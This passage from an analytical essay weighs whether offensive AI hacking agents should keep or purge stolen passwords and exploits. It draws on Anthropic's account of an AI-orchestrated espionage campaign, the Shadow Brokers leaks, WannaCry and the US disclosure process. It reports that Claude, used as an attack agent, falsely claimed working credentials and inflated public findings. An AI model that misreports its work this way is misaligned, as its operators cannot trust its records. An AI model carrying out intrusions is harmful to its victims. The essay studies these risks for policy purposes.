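Humans approved the move from scanning to exploitation and the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and they decided which data to take and keep. These reviews were short; in the database theft, the human worked for five to twenty minutes and the agent for two to six hours. The approvals limited what the agent could do alone, but Anthropic mentions no rule for deleting the agent's notes.

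Some of what the agent recorded was also false. Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. A team that inherited the files would have had to check them before relying on them.

All of this is Anthropic's own account, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that its models are capable and its safeguards work. Its report doesn't name the victims or include technical traces that outside researchers could look for. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a different operation with a similar kind of memory. A suspected China-linked group attacked a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform with an agent connected to Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts and the links between them over time. The agent used it to keep a lasting record of the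 systems it could attack. This makes the general picture of GTG-1002 more believable, though it doesn't confirm the details.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, including criminals and lone individuals, now uses the operating model the company described in November 2025. The report mentions PentAGI among the public systems that reproduce much of the necessary software.

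### Reasons a state might still purge

A service may have authority for only one operation. Suppose a minister allows a service to enter an arms broker's network for 90 days to trace one shipment. On day 91, the agent's memory still contains the broker's passwords. If a second team investigating tax evasion can search that memory and log in, it can use access that nobody approved for that purpose. Here the minister sets the conditions instead of a client, so the service should delete the passwords or lock them away until somebody approves a new operation. This reason applies only in states that actually limit their services.

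Third parties' interests also matter. Anthropic describes an espionage operation, which it links to Russia, that compromised at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers. The intruders redirected guests' connections and collected their device identifiers and internet addresses, then used this and other stolen data to focus on people connected with Ukraine. Even if a government could justify spying on an official, that would not justify keeping the records of a family in the next room.

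The access itself can spread further than anyone intended. An agent that remembers a Wi-Fi company's administrator password might use it at another hotel that no official chose as a target. Stuxnet, an older operation, also spread well beyond its target.

Even an intelligence service that cares about neither law nor bystanders has to worry that somebody will capture its agent's memory. The agent needs access to its records while it works, and operators often work from rented or compromised machines outside their own network. Records from a single operation would expose only that operation, but ten years of records may give whoever captures them every current foothold and enough evidence to show dozens of governments who broke into their systems.

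The NSA appears to have suffered a loss of this kind. The tools that leaked in 2016 could have come from a compromised server that the agency used for attacks, according to *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, a page from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. Alternatively, an employee may have left them exposed on a remote computer. Nobody has publicly established which explanation is right, or ruled out an insider.

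### What the Shadow Brokers released

So far, the usual answer has been to delete target secrets and keep reusable technique. The 2016 and 2017 leaks are a good test of that answer because they included both.

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that it said it had taken from the Equation Group, a team widely believed to be part of the NSA. Some of the tools exploited flaws unknown to the manufacturers. *NSA-Hacking 'Shadow Brokers' Reveal Spy-Penetrated Networks* (Hackett, 2016) reports that Cisco, Fortinet, Juniper and the Chinese firm Topsec had to rush out fixes for their equipment.

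On 31 October, the group published what was in effect a list of victims. SiliconANGLE's *Shadow Brokers releases list of servers hacked by the NSA* (2016) counts 352 internet addresses and 306 domain names, with dates from August 2000 to August 2010. Hackett notes that the targets included universities and email providers in China and that security experts considered the information old. According to Nextgov's *The Shadow Brokers Post List of Allegedly Hacker Servers* (2016), experts said that organisations could use the list, if authentic, to check whether the Equation Group had targeted them.

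The release of 14 April 2017 was closer to a stolen agent memory. The security researcher Matt Suiche analysed it the same day in *ShadowBrokers*. The release contained reusable Windows exploits, a program for running them, and records of a 2013 operation against EastNets, a Dubai company that connects banks to SWIFT, the network they use to send payment orders. The records included passwords, the layout of the company's network, and spreadsheets covering thousands of employee accounts and machines.

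The authenticity of these records is disputed. EastNets denied being hacked, and Reuters could not independently verify the documents (*Hacker Documents Show NSA Tools for Breaching Global Money Transfer System*, 2017). Swift's *Media FAQ* (2017) said there was no indication that Swift's own network or main messaging services had been compromised.

If the passwords were real, they were about four years old when they leaked, and EastNets could change any that still worked. The network layout would have been harder to replace, and it was both a target secret and reusable knowledge. Suiche pointed out that it showed how this type of company connects banks to SWIFT, which could help an intruder at dozens of similar companies.

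The exploits worked far more widely. Matthew Hickey, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press' *New leak suggests NSA penetrated Mideast banking networks* (2017), said he had used the leaked tools to break into "pretty much every Windows version" in his laboratory.

### From EternalBlue to WannaCry and NotPetya

One of those exploits, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows network file sharing to let an intruder run programs remotely on a vulnerable machine. The NSA reportedly kept the flaw from Microsoft for more than five years and told the company only after learning that somebody might have stolen the exploit. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers made EternalBlue public.

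On 12 May, 28 days after that release, other attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded payment to restore them. WannaCry spread by itself between vulnerable computers and infected more than 300,000 of them. Estimates of the damage range from 4 billion to over 8 billion US dollars.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. It hit Ukraine hardest and spread to companies in many other countries. It also used EternalBlue, but it collected passwords from the computers it infected and used them to reach machines that had Microsoft's fix. One unpatched computer could therefore endanger a network that was otherwise up to date.

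Neither attack needed the NSA's records of past targets. If the agency had purged every password and network map from its files but kept EternalBlue, the thieves would still have had the exploit that both worms used.

### Which half is more dangerous

A stolen exploit endangers everyone running an unpatched copy of the vulnerable software, while a stolen password usually endangers one organisation until someone changes it. If that comparison is right, a rule that deletes secrets but keeps technique protects against the smaller danger.

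The two-number method used earlier to sort memories can't detect this problem. It counts general gain as a benefit because it measures how much an item helps against unseen *authorised* targets, but the same item would also help a thief attack unwilling ones. The danger is roughly the number of exposed organisations multiplied by the added chance of a break-in at each. The following invented figures assume that a thief attacks every exposed organisation once.

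| Stolen item | Companies exposed | Added chance at each | Expected extra break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account's password, still working | 1 | 45% | 0.45 |
| Service account's password, after Marrowby changes it | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Flaw in the scheduling software, before a fix | 250 | 60% | 150 |
| Same flaw, after 200 companies install the fix | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Rule of thumb about test copies, which thieves already know | 5,000 | 0% | 0 |

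Even after four in five companies have installed the fix, the flaw is far more dangerous than the password was when it worked. The rule of thumb is harmless, so only some kinds of technique are dangerous, above all working exploits for flaws that many systems still have.

Secrets can also expose many organisations. Anthropic describes how suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, an attacker spent about three weeks using a stolen key to an AI service to attack other organisations. The number of organisations an item exposes therefore matters more than whether it is technique or a secret. The harm at each organisation also matters, since one password to a hospital's life-support systems could be worse than an exploit for a thousand restaurant websites.

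Defenders can patch their systems against a stolen exploit. Without Microsoft's fix, WannaCry would probably have done much more damage. But the fix had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and for 105 days when NotPetya did, and millions of computers were still vulnerable in late 2018. Microsoft didn't release a free fix for some old versions of Windows, such as XP, until the day after WannaCry began. Many owners are also slow to change leaked passwords, but a single owner can make a password useless by changing it, whereas an exploit remains useful until nearly everyone has patched.

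Storing a technique also adds little danger if it's already public. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, so deleting an agent's notes on how to use them would not have prevented much. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, the ability to coordinate tools and agents, now distinguishes high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does.

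That finding makes individual tricks less important, but an agent can also store orchestration. In the Russian operation, the human mainly refined the stored instructions that directed the agents. Anyone who stole those instructions could learn how to run a whole campaign, even if every tool in it was public.

Organising old public material for a model may also make it more useful. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers experimenting with a Claude skill built from more than 85,000 vulnerability cases, which a Chinese reporting platform had gathered between 2010 and 2016. Google's analysts say such examples can help a model notice flaws it might otherwise miss, but they don't measure the effect.

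A more recent objection is that deleting an exploit achieves little if a capable model can find the flaw again. Some evidence for this came in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first exploit for a previously unknown flaw that it believes attackers developed with AI. The flaw let an intruder skip the second step of a two-step login in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. The analysts had "high confidence" that a model had helped to find and exploit it, partly because the code contained tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. Criminals planned to use the exploit against many systems, but Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have stopped them.

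This case shows that a model can probably help attackers find a new flaw, but not that it would find a *particular* flaw again after an operator had deleted it from memory. To test that, researchers could give a model old software containing a known flaw, make sure neither its training data nor its memory describes the flaw, and measure how often the model finds it and at what cost. The Google case is also a reason to keep purging passwords, because the exploit worked only for intruders who already had a valid username and password.

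If models do rediscover flaws easily, deletion protects people less, but secret retention also becomes harder to defend. A service that keeps a flaw for its own use is betting that its rivals won't find or obtain it. A Chinese hacking group had reportedly used a version of the NSA's tools since March 2016, a year before their release in April 2017, probably after finding and adapting them. If the NSA had deleted its copy of EternalBlue before the theft, the tool would have stayed out of the leak, but computers would have remained vulnerable until the flaw was fixed. For a serious flaw in widely used software, telling the maker therefore matters more than deleting the flaw from the agent's memory.

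### The US procedure for keeping or disclosing flaws

The United States already has a procedure for making this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" means the competing interests of different parts of government. The process dates from the Obama administration, and the White House published its charter in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked the publication to concern about secret government hacking tools that had gotten out of government control and contributed to attacks in the US and abroad.

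When an agency finds a flaw that is new and not publicly known, it submits the flaw to a review board with members from ten departments and agencies. Some of these, such as the Department of Commerce, have reason to care about the companies and customers at risk, while the intelligence agencies can explain what they would lose by disclosing the flaw. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence or law enforcement. Under the charter, disclosure is the right choice in most cases. If the government keeps a flaw secret, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

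These are sensible questions for an agent's memory too, and the yearly review is especially useful because a flaw's value and danger change over time. But the process was already in place while the NSA held EternalBlue, and the public doesn't know whether the reviewers allowed the agency to keep the flaw or never reviewed it.

The process also leaves out much of what an offensive agent stores. It covers flaws in products, so it doesn't apply to a ministry's passwords, a foothold in its mail server or a list of compromised hotels. It excludes badly configured systems, so the board wouldn't review the discovery that a company had left a test copy of its website open to the internet. It doesn't cover a method for combining flaws that are already public, either. The government can also withhold a flaw from the process if it has promised a foreign partner or a private company not to disclose it.

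A flaw can still be stolen after a board approves keeping it, so the board has to consider the likelihood of theft when it decides. A board could reasonably decide to keep EternalBlue on the assumption that only the NSA had it, but that decision would become disastrous once somebody copied the file. If theft is suspected, the flaw should be disclosed to the software's maker immediately, without waiting for the next annual review.

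Agents may also find flaws faster than a board of officials can review them. It would be safer for a service to keep each new flaw in a restricted file, as a testing firm should, and to tell the maker after a fixed period unless an official approves an extension. If agents could keep everything until the board caught up, they would in effect have permission to keep flaws it had not reviewed. If the board allows an exploit for one operation, software can supply it for that operation and remove it from the agent's working environment afterwards.
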